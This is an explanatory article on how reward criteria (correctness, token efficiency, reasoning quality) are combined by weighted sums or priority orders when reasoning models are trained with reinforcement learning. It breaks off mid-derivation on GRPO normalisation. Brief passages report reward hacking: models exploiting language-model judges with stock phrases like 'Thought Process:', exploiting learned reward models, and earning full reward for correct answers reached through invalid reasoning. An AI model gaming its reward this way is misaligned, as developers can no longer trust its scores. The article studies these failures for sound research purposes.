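# Rewarding correctness, efficiency and reasoning quality together: weighted sums and priority orderings in the training of reasoning models

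## What is combined when a reasoning model is trained on several criteria?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. In this working, called the chain of thought, the model tries an approach, checks a sum, and sometimes abandons the approach and starts over. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program or a second model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

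The simplest reward for a mathematics problem is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers often also want the model to reach the answer without thousands of needless tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), because each token takes computing time. They may also want reasoning that a person can follow and that supports the conclusion. To combine correctness, efficiency and reasoning quality, a developer can add their scores with weights, so that a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Alternatively, the developer can rank the criteria, so that length, for example, matters only between answers that are equally right.

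### Learning from checked answers

Researchers call the basic method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can verify the answer. The best-known demonstration is from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a pretrained language model for right answers and for putting its chain of thought between the proper tags. They placed no other constraint on the reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

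For each question the DeepSeek team sampled 16 complete responses. One such response, reasoning and answer together, is a rollout. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, judges each rollout only against the others for the same prompt. It turns the reward r_i of rollout i into an advantage A_i:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Take four rollouts for one problem, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. The sign gives the direction of the update: training makes the tokens of the three right rollouts more probable and those of the wrong one less so. (This is the standard deviation as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, define it, with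 a division by the number of rollouts. The worked examples of Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, divide by one fewer, which here would give +0.50 and −1.50.)

If all four rollouts are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. One reason to add a second criterion, such as length, is that it would break this tie. GRPO also applies a single advantage to every token in a rollout, so a false step in a rollout with a right answer is reinforced as much as the sound steps around it.

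### How each criterion becomes a number

Programs can check correctness in both mathematics and code, but they make mistakes. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answer, standardizes the notation and compares the result with a reference. For code, it runs the submission against a set of tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such mistakes and found that rule-based answer checkers seldom accept a wrong answer but reject a fair number of right ones. These checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Code tests tend to make the opposite mistake, because a wrong program can pass if the tests aren't thorough.

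Many rejections of correct answers have nothing to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used checkers. The checkers' acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, so a model could lose its reward for putting a full stop after the right answer. One checker also accepted wrong answers. It tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the true value was 10,000 or more.

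Some developers instead use a language model as the checker, because it handles unusual notation better, but it also accepts wrong answers more often. According to Gupta and Joshi, random checker errors multiply the learning signal by a factor J, equal to 1 minus the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model on the same benchmark accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a J of about 0.50.

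Random error mostly slows learning. Errors that the model can learn to provoke are worse, and language-model judges make many of them. Single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false-acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Gupta and Joshi report that in a training run against a judge with this weakness, 94.26% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

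Efficiency is the easiest criterion to measure because tokens can be counted exactly, but the count has to be compared with something. *Magistral* (2025), the French AI company Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, uses a fixed limit, with a penalty that starts only when a response nears the maximum length and then grows linearly. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) compares the length of each correct response with the average for correct responses to the same prompt, so that a long solution is not penalized for the difficulty of the problem. Under either method, a model can easily improve its length score by guessing at once and stopping. A token count also doesn't show whether any of the reasoning was wasted.

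Reasoning quality is the hardest criterion to define, and developers have used the term for quite different things. The most modest is a language-consistency check. DeepSeek's early model mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, so Guo and colleagues added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This reward is a simple count that a model can satisfy easily. It does not measure whether the argument is valid, and adding it slightly lowered performance.

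A step-level reward model (often called a "process reward model") is meant to measure the validity of reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which splits the response into steps at each line break, has the reward model score each step given the prompt and the earlier steps, and averages the scores. Developers train these reward models beforehand on a fixed collection of reasoning, but a model in reinforcement learning soon writes things unlike anything in that collection, especially on difficult problems, where the scores are least reliable. The scores also depend on style. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, 43% of the reward a model had gained against a step-level reward model disappeared when the experimenters rephrased its responses. Guo and colleagues avoided all learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had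 seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

The remaining option is a judge model that reads the whole chain of thought. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models and asked eight models, including one of those three, to flag the solutions with a reasoning error. Without the reference answer, the judges averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.637, where guessing would give 0.5. With it, they averaged 0.796, mostly because they could compare final answers. They caught many more errors in solutions with wrong final answers, but there was no evidence that they caught more in solutions with right ones. If a developer gives the judge the answer key, the score meant for reasoning quality may therefore largely reward correctness again.

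Human readers also disagree about reasoning quality, especially about where an error first occurs. When six annotators assessed a pilot set for the same study, pairs of them agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the answer was right and 85.9% on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43.4% on which step was the first false one. A separate rating for overall coherence was the same in 92.2% of judgements, and Yeadon and colleagues dropped it as uninformative. A training signal can therefore probably be based on whether a chain of thought contains a mistake. Step-level scoring requires locating the mistake, and even expert readers don't agree on that often enough to provide a reliable standard.

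### Adding the scores, or ranking them

A weighted sum multiplies each criterion's score by a fixed number and adds the results:

R = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × quality

According to Liu and colleagues, developers usually compute a weighted sum of the rewards for each rollout and give it to GRPO as a single reward. The sum is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Developers have to set the weights by hand, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the weights' effect in practice.

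In a lexicographic order, a lower criterion decides only between options that tie on every higher one, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words that share the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains the standard definition for reinforcement learning, which ranks policies. A policy here is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The best policy maximises the expected value of the first reward, then maximises the second among all policies that do so, and so on down the list. Applied strictly, with accuracy ranked above token use, this definition prefers a policy with 80.1% accuracy to one with 80.0%, however many more tokens it uses.

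The same rule can rank individual rollouts. Suppose the four rollouts from the GRPO example have the scores below. Efficiency is 1 minus the share of a 10,000-token budget that the rollout used, and quality is the share of its steps that are valid. The lexicographic order compares correctness first, then quality, then efficiency. The weights in the column headings are in the same order as in the formula.

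| Rollout | Tokens | Correctness | Efficiency | Quality | Sum with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Sum with weights 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | Lexicographic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, long | 9,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.82 (3rd) | 0.46 (4th) | 2nd |
| B: correct, short | 2,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.96 (1st) | 0.88 (1st) | 1st |
| C: wrong, short | 1,000 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.24 (4th) | 0.60 (3rd) | 4th |
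| D: correct, one flawed step | 3,000 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.92 (2nd) | 0.80 (2nd) | 3rd |

Every ranking puts B in the same place, but they differ on A, which is sound but slow. Even with a heavy weight on correctness, the weighted sum ranks A below D, because D gains 0.12 by using 6,000 fewer tokens and loses only 0.02 for its flawed step. The lexicographic order places A second, ahead of D, because it doesn't let saved tokens make up for a flawed step.

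With the weight shifted towards efficiency, A also falls behind C, and a wrong answer now outranks a right one. A's advantage was +0.58 on correctness alone but is −1.36 under this second set of weights, so training makes the model less likely to produce a response that was correct and free of errors.

Swapping the two lower criteria, so that efficiency comes before quality, changes the order to B, D, A, C. Quality then has no effect on the ranking, because no two of these rollouts have the same token count and there are no ties for it to break. Any finely graded criterion will have this effect on the criteria below it. The usual remedy is to allow some slack, so that a small enough loss on the higher criterion counts as a tie.

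Working systems often combine weighted sums with priority orderings. In Mistral's recipe, format takes priority over the other criteria, and a response in the wrong format gets 0 and no further grading. A response in the right format gets 0.1, plus 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for keeping to one language, minus at most 0.1 for length. It therefore scores at least 0.9 if the answer is correct and at most 0.2 if it is wrong, so the sum ranks correct answers above wrong ones, much as a priority order would.

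### Why the criteria conflict

How the criteria are combined matters because the best rollout on one criterion usually isn't the best on the others, though sometimes it is. For example, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their finished model still overthinks simple questions, and cutting the excess reasoning should barely lower its scores on the other criteria.

Harder problems need longer responses. Arora and Zanette estimate that school-level word problems take a few hundred tokens and competition questions take thousands. In DeepSeek's training run, the reward had no term for length, yet responses grew steadily longer as accuracy rose, and the added text included checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches. Longer responses are less efficient, but on some problems the model needs the extra length to reach the answer. Efficiency also conflicts with reasoning quality, because a check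 that finds no error still adds tokens. DeepSeek later reported that a reward model that constrained length had held back the published scores of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and that results improved further once the developers removed the restriction.

Correctness and reasoning quality are separate criteria because a model can reach the right answer through faulty steps. Ye and colleagues give an example from their training data in which four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one is counterfeit, and the task is to find the smallest number of weighings that will identify it. The model begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Those sides would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so the deductions that follow have no support. The model still answers two weighings, which matches the reference answer, and receives the full reward.

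They also express the expected reward as a formula. Let α be the probability that the model reasons validly, and ε the probability that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward is α + ε(1 − α), where the second term is the reward for lucky answers. With α at 0.6 and ε at 0.25, the total is 0.70, and one in seven rewarded rollouts contains invalid reasoning. On a harder problem, where α is 0.1 and ε is unchanged, the total is 0.325, and more than two thirds of rewarded rollouts contain invalid reasoning. Lucky answers are therefore likely to do the most harm on difficult problems, which are the ones developers most want the model to learn from.

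Estimates of how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning vary widely. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, 24 of 154 correct answers, about 16%, contained a reasoning error. Ye and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude judge samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and it found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct ones. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports 50% to 69% for three models of similar size, counting any correct answer whose reasoning scored below 0.8 on the paper's scale. These studies used different models, tasks and definitions of a flaw, so the numbers do not form a trend. The definition alone could change the numbers a lot. The physics annotators, for instance, marked the first false claim in a solution whether or not the answer depended on it.

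A model may even correct a flawed step later in its reasoning. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, 49.5% of the responses with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. In some, the model relied on memorised facts that happened to be true. In others, it made a mistake, partly recognised it and corrected itself. A strict step-level score penalises both kinds of response, although the second is close to the self-checking that developers hope to see.

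## What can a weighted sum express that a priority order cannot, and the reverse?

The weights in a sum set how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another. In the worked example with four rollouts, the first set of weights gave correctness 0.7 and efficiency 0.2, and every 1,000 tokens lowered the efficiency score by 0.1. Saving 1,000 tokens per response therefore adds 0.02 to the average reward, as much as a gain of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy. With the second set of weights, 0.3 and 0.6, the same saving adds as much as a gain of 20 points. A weighted sum works best when a developer can say how much each criterion is worth relative to the others. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the example of a mine that produces several minerals, where the market prices are the natural weights.

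A weighted sum can let a developer give up one point of accuracy to halve the cost, which a strict priority (lexicographic) order doesn't allow. But a weighted sum can't rule out every such trade in advance. If its weights are very unequal, it can sometimes imitate a priority order. Whether it does depends on the shape of the trade-off, and on whether the developer wants to rank single responses or whole policies.

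### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory, the mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty, makes the difference precise. Its basic object is the lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes. A language model with a fixed prompt is a lottery over responses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that preferences among lotteries amount to maximising the average of a single number, called utility, exactly when they meet four conditions. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set them out as follows:

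- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and r in the ranking, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

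A priority order violates the last condition, continuity. Suppose a reward gives 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a long correct answer and 1.2 for a short correct answer. A gamble with a 5/6 chance of a short correct answer and a 1/6 chance of a wrong one averages 1, so it ties with a long correct answer, as continuity requires. Under a priority order that ranks accuracy first and length second, the gamble loses to the long correct answer if it has any chance of error, even one in a billion. With no chance of error it wins, so there is no probability at which the two tie.

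In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences that meet the other three conditions, but not necessarily continuity, still have a utility in the form of a list of numbers. To compare two lotteries, one averages each entry and then compares the lists lexicographically. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had also briefly considered lexicographic utility, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025). Anyone who accepts these three conditions therefore either maximises a single number or follows a lexicographic order. The single number can be any function of the response, not just a weighted sum of the criteria, so it could reward brevity only when the answer is right.

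The lists in Hausner's theorem are not unique, because adding a multiple of a higher entry to a lower one leaves the order unchanged. If accuracy is ranked first, for example, a developer could add a large correctness bonus to the length score without changing how policies are ranked. The length score only matters between policies of equal accuracy, and those receive the same bonus. In a weighted sum, the bonus would change the exchange rate between accuracy and length.

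If both criteria vary continuously, no formula can represent a priority order as a single score. Each level of accuracy would need its own interval of the number line to hold the scores for all possible lengths at that accuracy, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, but there are more levels of accuracy than rational numbers. If the first criterion has only two levels, as when a single response is either right or wrong, a single score works because two intervals are enough.

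### One infinitely bad outcome

Hausner's theorem does not specify how many entries the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues showed that it needs two under a condition they call Safety First. This condition applies when one outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. They also assume that preferences among the other outcomes are continuous. The first entry of the utility is then −1 for the unsafe outcome and 0 for every other, and the second is an ordinary utility for the safe outcomes. The lottery with the higher probability of safety is better, and if the probabilities are equal, the one with the better safe outcomes on average is better.

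The paper has safety guardrails in mind, but a wrong answer can take the place of the unsafe outcome. The result is a ranking of policies by accuracy in which only the correct answers can break a tie. The length of a wrong answer has no effect, because the condition treats all wrong answers as equally bad. (Correctness gates, which later sections cover, have the same feature.)

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is probably not infinitely bad. Most developers would accept one extra error in a billion answers to halve their computing costs. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only criteria that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

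They also extend the theory to sequences of decisions. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. If past events don't affect preferences about the future, Hausner's theorem leads to a process in which each event has a list of rewards and the policy maximises their totals lexicographically. With suitable discounting of later rewards, a finite process of this kind has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward.

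It isn't true of constrained decision processes, where the aim is to optimize one criterion while keeping another within a limit. Suppose a model can answer in a long mode, with 95% accuracy and 8,000 tokens, or in a short mode, with 70% accuracy and 2,000 tokens. The table gives the best policy under each rule.

| Rule | Share of long responses | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first, then fewest tokens | 100% | 95% | 8,000 |
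| Fewest tokens with accuracy of at least 90% | 80% | 90% | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, 1,000 tokens worth less than 4.2 points of accuracy | 100% | 95% | 8,000 |
| Weighted sum, 1,000 tokens worth more than 4.2 points | 0% | 70% | 2,000 |

Only the constraint leads to a random mixture of the two modes, and this violates independence. The mixture is better than always using the long mode because it meets the limit with fewer tokens. Under independence, replacing a fifth of the long responses with short ones could be an improvement only if the short mode were better than the long one, but it is worse because it misses the limit on its own. Constrained processes therefore violate both independence and continuity, while lexicographic ones violate only continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the two processes' different behaviour to this difference.

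### Reaching the best policy and ranking all of them

A developer might not care whether one reward can reproduce a whole ranking of policies, as long as it makes the right policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, separate these problems. A reward that makes a given policy optimal always exists if the policy doesn't randomise and depends only on the current state. Reproducing a whole ranking is much harder. If the ranking depends only on the policies' average scores on several criteria, a single reward can reproduce it only when the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those scores.

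A lexicographic order fails this test unless the criteria are degenerate, meaning that each is constant, equivalent to another or the exact opposite of another. Outside degenerate cases, constraints and ranking policies by their worst score also fail it. Skalse and Abate prefer this stricter test because training in complex environments seldom finds the optimal policy, so the reward has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training produces. Their argument applies fairly strongly to language models, whose developers stop training long before any optimum.

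If only the best policy matters, a weighted sum can often reproduce a priority order. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) describes the standard method for finite problems, which gives the i-th of m criteria the weight B^(m−i). The constant B must be large enough that the smallest possible difference on a higher criterion outweighs the largest possible difference on everything below it. For example, if a model gives one fixed answer to each of 1,000 problems, two different accuracies are at least 0.001 apart. With accuracy weighted 1 and brevity scored from 0 to 1, any positive weight on brevity below 0.001 leads to the lexicographic optimum. This threshold covers the worst case, and much less extreme weights can be enough. In the scheduling paper, B = 2 gave the lexicographic solution for the test problems that the solver finished in time.

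Policies that randomise can have arbitrarily close accuracies, so the argument from the smallest difference no longer works. In a finite decision process, some weight still reaches the lexicographic optimum. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) notes that the combinations of average scores such policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. The lexicographic optimum is one of these corners, and a small enough weight on brevity changes the objective too little to move the best point away from it.

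A smooth trade-off has no corner there. Let s be brevity, from 0 for the longest responses to 1 for the shortest, and suppose that accuracy falls with brevity as follows:

accuracy = 0.80 − 0.10 s²

The lexicographic optimum is at brevity s = 0, where accuracy is 0.80. A weighted sum maximises 0.80 − 0.10s² + λs. Its slope, λ − 0.20s, is zero at s = 5λ, so the optimal s rises with λ until it reaches its maximum of 1 at λ = 0.2. Up to that point, accuracy at the optimum is 0.80 − 2.5λ², so every positive λ lowers accuracy. With λ at 0.02, brevity is 0.1 and accuracy is 0.799. With λ at 0.1, brevity is 0.5 and accuracy is 0.775.

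This is because the slope of accuracy at s = 0 is zero. Shortening responses slightly loses almost no accuracy, so any positive λ makes some shortening worthwhile. Only λ = 0 keeps the full 0.80, but the reward then no longer distinguishes short responses from long ones of equal accuracy.

The smooth curve is probably the better picture of training a language model, because the number of possible responses is enormous and training changes the model's parameters in small continuous steps. The problem is still technically finite, since the vocabulary and the response length are limited. The curve also shows how demanding a strict priority is. At λ = 0.02, the model gives up a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy for a tenth of all the brevity available. Many developers would accept that exchange, but the lexicographic order forbids it.

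### Pareto fronts and the points that weights miss

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Strict priority orders can reach only a few points on this front. Two criteria allow two orders, which lead to the two ends of the front, and three criteria allow six. The main advantage of weighted sums over strict orders is that they can reach many points in between.

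A weighted sum with positive weights can select only what *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) calls supported points, and the Pareto front may include other points that no choice of weights selects. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* adapts an example from a 1982 paper by White, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two criteria. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the first two actions are worth 3w and 3(1 − w), and the larger of these is always at least 1.5. The third action is always worth 1, so no weights select it, although neither of the other actions dominates it and someone who wants a balance might well prefer it to both.

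If the agent can randomise, it can choose each of the first two actions half the time and get an average of (1.5, 1.5). This dominates (1, 1), so the point that the weights missed is no longer on the Pareto front. More generally, *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) states that with stochastic policies, the Pareto front is the same as the set of policies that are optimal for some weights. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for any combining rule under which an improvement on one criterion always raises the combined score, the best policy is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies, where K is the number of criteria.

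The classic objection that weighted sums miss parts of the front has less force for language models than for deterministic controllers, because language models sample their tokens at random, but it still applies. In the example with two response modes, 90% accuracy is on the front, but a developer who adjusts the weight will get either 95% or 70%. At the critical weight of 4.2 points per 1,000 tokens, all mixtures of the two modes earn the same reward, so training has no incentive to find the one the developer wants. The theorems also concern all stochastic policies, while training searches only those the network can represent. Sometimes a mixture is itself undesirable. The 2014 survey mentions medicine, where it may be wrong to choose a patient's treatment at random.

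If the criteria apply to the same process, as they do when one response receives several scores, their weighted sum is itself a reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the problem then reduces to an ordinary decision process, so standard algorithms apply, which partly explains why weighted sums are popular. Priority orders need their own algorithms, at least when they are used to rank policies.

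### Single responses and whole policies

Developers can easily mistake a reward that puts correctness first when ranking single responses for one that puts it first when ranking policies. Take the reward c + λs, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is brevity between 0 and 1, and λ is positive but below 1. Every correct response earns at least 1, which is more than any wrong response can earn. Between two responses with the same c, the shorter one earns more. This weighted sum therefore ranks single responses in exact lexicographic order, by correctness first and then by brevity.

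The average reward of a policy, however, is its accuracy plus λ times its mean brevity, so a gain of δ/λ in mean brevity offsets a loss of δ in accuracy. Suppose λ is 0.5, and one policy has 80% accuracy and a mean brevity of 0.30, while another has 78% accuracy and a mean brevity of 0.40. The first averages 0.95 and the second 0.98, so training favours the less accurate policy, even though every correct response still earns more than every wrong one. The extra reward comes from shortening the other responses, most of which are as correct as before.

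Mistral's recipe has the same property. A correct answer earns 0.9, so a drop of one percentage point in accuracy lowers the average reward by only 0.009. That loss would be offset if 9% of responses went from the full length penalty of 0.1 to none.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes two levels at which scores can be combined. "Expected scalarised returns" means combining the scores of each outcome and then averaging the results, while "scalarised expected returns" means averaging each score first and then combining the averages. In the guide's example, expected scalarised returns suit a commuter who is fined for every late arrival, because each journey counts separately. Scalarised expected returns suit a commuter with a flexible employer, because early days can make up for late ones and the average journey is what matters. Both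 calculations give the same result for a weighted sum, but they can lead to very different policies under other rules.

GRPO scores each rollout separately, so a priority order written into the reward applies to individual rollouts. To protect the policy's overall accuracy, an algorithm has to work with averages or their gradients. Even then, it protects only the total. If a policy gains one correct answer in algebra and loses one in geometry, its accuracy is unchanged, and a priority order treats the old and new policies as tied on accuracy.

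Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a single reward ranks individual outcomes in the same order as two prioritised criteria. A driver wants the most enjoyable trip within a budget for motorway tolls. The state includes the money left, and the reward is the trip's enjoyment if the trip is affordable, or a penalty that grows with the excess if it is not. If the driver can collect enjoyment along the way, the penalty also includes a constant larger than all the enjoyment a trip could offer. This works for the same reason as keeping λ below 1. As with that reward, the ranking applies only to single trips, so a policy can have a high average reward and still overspend on a few of them.

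### Slack

Exact ties between average scores almost never occur, so a priority order of policies needs some slack. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* defines it by elimination. Write J_i(π) for the average score of policy π on criterion i and ε_i for the slack on that criterion. Starting from the set Π_0 of all policies, each round keeps the policies that come close enough to the best remaining one:

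Π_(i+1) = { π in Π_i : (highest J_i in Π_i) − J_i(π) ≤ ε_i }

If the highest possible accuracy is 0.80 and the slack is 0.01, every policy with an accuracy of at least 0.79 remains a candidate. The next criterion then determines the choice among these candidates.

On the smooth curve above, a slack of 0.01 lets brevity rise to about 0.32. A weight of λ = 0.063 leads to the same point, so slack and weights are interchangeable on a known curve. They respond differently when the curve changes. Suppose accuracy falls more slowly as brevity rises, following 0.80 − 0.02 s². The same weight now pushes brevity to 1 and accuracy down to 0.78, twice the earlier loss. The same slack stops brevity at 0.71, with accuracy at 0.79. A weight fixes the rate at which accuracy is traded for brevity, so the total loss depends on the curve, whereas slack caps the total loss whatever the rate. Slack is therefore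 safer for a developer who knows how much accuracy they can accept losing but not the shape of the curve.

Slack also has drawbacks. If developers apply it directly to pairs of policies, the comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose three policies have accuracies of 0.800, 0.795 and 0.790, each less accurate one is shorter, and the slack is 0.006. The second beats the first on length and the third beats the second on length, but the first beats the third on accuracy. The definition above avoids this by comparing every policy with the most accurate one available, but the winner can then change when training finds a more accurate policy. With a slack of 0.01, for example, finding a policy with 0.81 accuracy would rule out the one at 0.795.

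Slack also brings back the random mixtures that strict priority avoids. In the example with two response modes, a slack of five points on accuracy selects the mixture of 80% long and 20% short responses, just as the constraint did. However, a constraint requires the developer to set a target in advance, and a target of 90% is useless if the model can only reach 85%. With slack, the developer only has to decide how far accuracy may fall below the best the model can reach.

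### Learning in priority order

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* contains two families of algorithms for problems of this kind. In the first, value-based family, the agent learns a Q-function for each criterion, which estimates the total future reward on that criterion after a given action in a given state. To choose an action, the agent keeps those whose estimate on the first criterion is within a tolerance τ of the best, then narrows these down by the second criterion, and so on.

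This procedure converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the problem is finite, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the tolerance τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. The last condition is hard to meet deliberately because nobody knows the gaps beforehand. For larger tolerances, the loss on the first criterion is at most τ/(1 − γ) in the limit, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this bound is a hundred times the tolerance. Small losses at each step can add up, which would matter for a language model that chooses thousands of tokens per response.

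The second family adjusts the policy directly, as GRPO does. Once training has brought the first criterion to a level k, the algorithm maximises the second on the condition that the first stays above k − τ. It enforces this floor with a multiplier that sets the weight on the first criterion, rising while that criterion's score is below the floor and falling while it is above. To save time, the algorithm trains on all the criteria at once, with slower learning rates for the lower-priority ones. Each update is a weighted sum of the criteria's gradients, but unlike in an ordinary weighted sum, the algorithm keeps changing the weights in response to the scores.

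The paper's experiments used small simulated environments. In a grid with unsafe squares, the value-based method was the safest but never obtained any reward. The two policy-based methods were about as safe as most of their rivals and obtained the most reward. In a driving task at a busy junction, no algorithm avoided collisions better than chance, but the lexicographic ones still increased their reward on the second criterion, which the paper describes as failing gracefully. For a reasoning model, the equivalent would be learning to write short answers to problems it cannot solve.

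Another approach changes the direction of each update. If following the gradient of a lower criterion would reduce a higher one, the algorithm projects that gradient onto the nearest direction that wouldn't. *LPPG-RL* (2025) requires the update direction d to satisfy g·d ≥ 0 for the gradient g of every higher criterion, and proves that no higher criterion falls if the steps are small enough. The permitted step size is proportional to g·d, so it shrinks to zero as the update becomes perpendicular to g. In the smooth trade-off, for example, the gradient of accuracy is zero at s = 0, so the rule permits a move towards brevity, but any nonzero step lowers accuracy. Tercan and Prabhu therefore add a safety margin, which requires the update to point at least slightly towards improvement on the higher criteria. On a navigation benchmark with six objectives, their method failed without a margin and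 succeeded with a suitable one.

### Why thresholds break the Bellman equation

Tercan and Prabhu use thresholds instead of slack. The user says how good is good enough on each criterion, and any score above that level counts as a tie. They compare slack to asking to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time, and a threshold to asking to arrive within 30 minutes. Most earlier algorithms for such problems adapted Q-learning, which relies on the Bellman optimality equation:

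Q*(s, a) = average of [ R + γ × (highest Q* in the next state) ]

Here R is the immediate reward for action a in state s. The equation assumes that the agent will later take the best action on the criterion in question, but under a threshold order it often won't. If two actions are both good enough on the first criterion, the agent takes the one that is better on the second, even if it is worse on the first. The estimate for the first criterion then includes rewards that the agent will never collect.

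In a small maze, for example, the agent should above all reach a goal, which gives the only reward R on the first criterion, and should also avoid penalty squares. The direct two-step path crosses a penalty square, so the sensible route is a four-step detour. A single threshold for the whole maze doesn't produce this route. Discounting makes every action except the last worth less than R, so the agent optimizes only for reaching the goal and walks straight through the penalty square.

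Slack on each action also fails. To permit the detour at the start, the slack has to be at least Rγ(1 − γ²). To make the agent step into the goal at the end instead of wandering beside it, the slack has to be below R(1 − γ). Both conditions can hold only if γ is below about 0.62, and practitioners usually set γ close to 1. With γ at 0.9, the slack would have to be at least 0.171R and less than 0.1R.

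A second difficulty is that the right action can depend on what has already happened. A driver who has spent most of the toll budget should choose differently from one at the same junction who has spent nothing. One solution is to record the history in the state. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), for example, uses a first criterion that depends on the worst single cost of a journey, and its algorithm stores the worst cost so far in the state. A language model's state already contains the history needed to apply a limit on response length, because it includes all the text the model has written. It doesn't contain the history needed for a threshold on average accuracy, since whether the model can get one problem wrong and still meet the threshold depends on its answers to all the others.

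Policy-gradient methods avoid the Bellman equation because they don't need to learn optimal values. Tercan and Prabhu tested their projection method on two maze tasks of the kinds that defeat thresholded Q-learning. It found policies with a 90% success rate in 7 of 10 runs on one task and 4 of 10 on the other. GRPO also learns no value function, so developers who use it to train reasoning models avoid this problem too. However, gradients estimated from a handful of rollouts are noisy, and Tercan and Prabhu warn that their projections may be sensitive to this kind of noise.

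## Why do the chosen weights not fix the trade-off a model learns?

In the reward c + λs, where c measures correctness and s measures brevity, the weight λ sets how much accuracy a gain in brevity can offset. But GRPO trains on advantages instead of the reward, and it divides by the group's standard deviation to compute them, which can cancel λ entirely.

### How a small length term reaches full strength

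Suppose all four rollouts for a problem are correct. Subtracting the mean removes the 1 that each earned for correctness, and λ then appears both above and below the line:

A_i = λ(s_i − mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s_i − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

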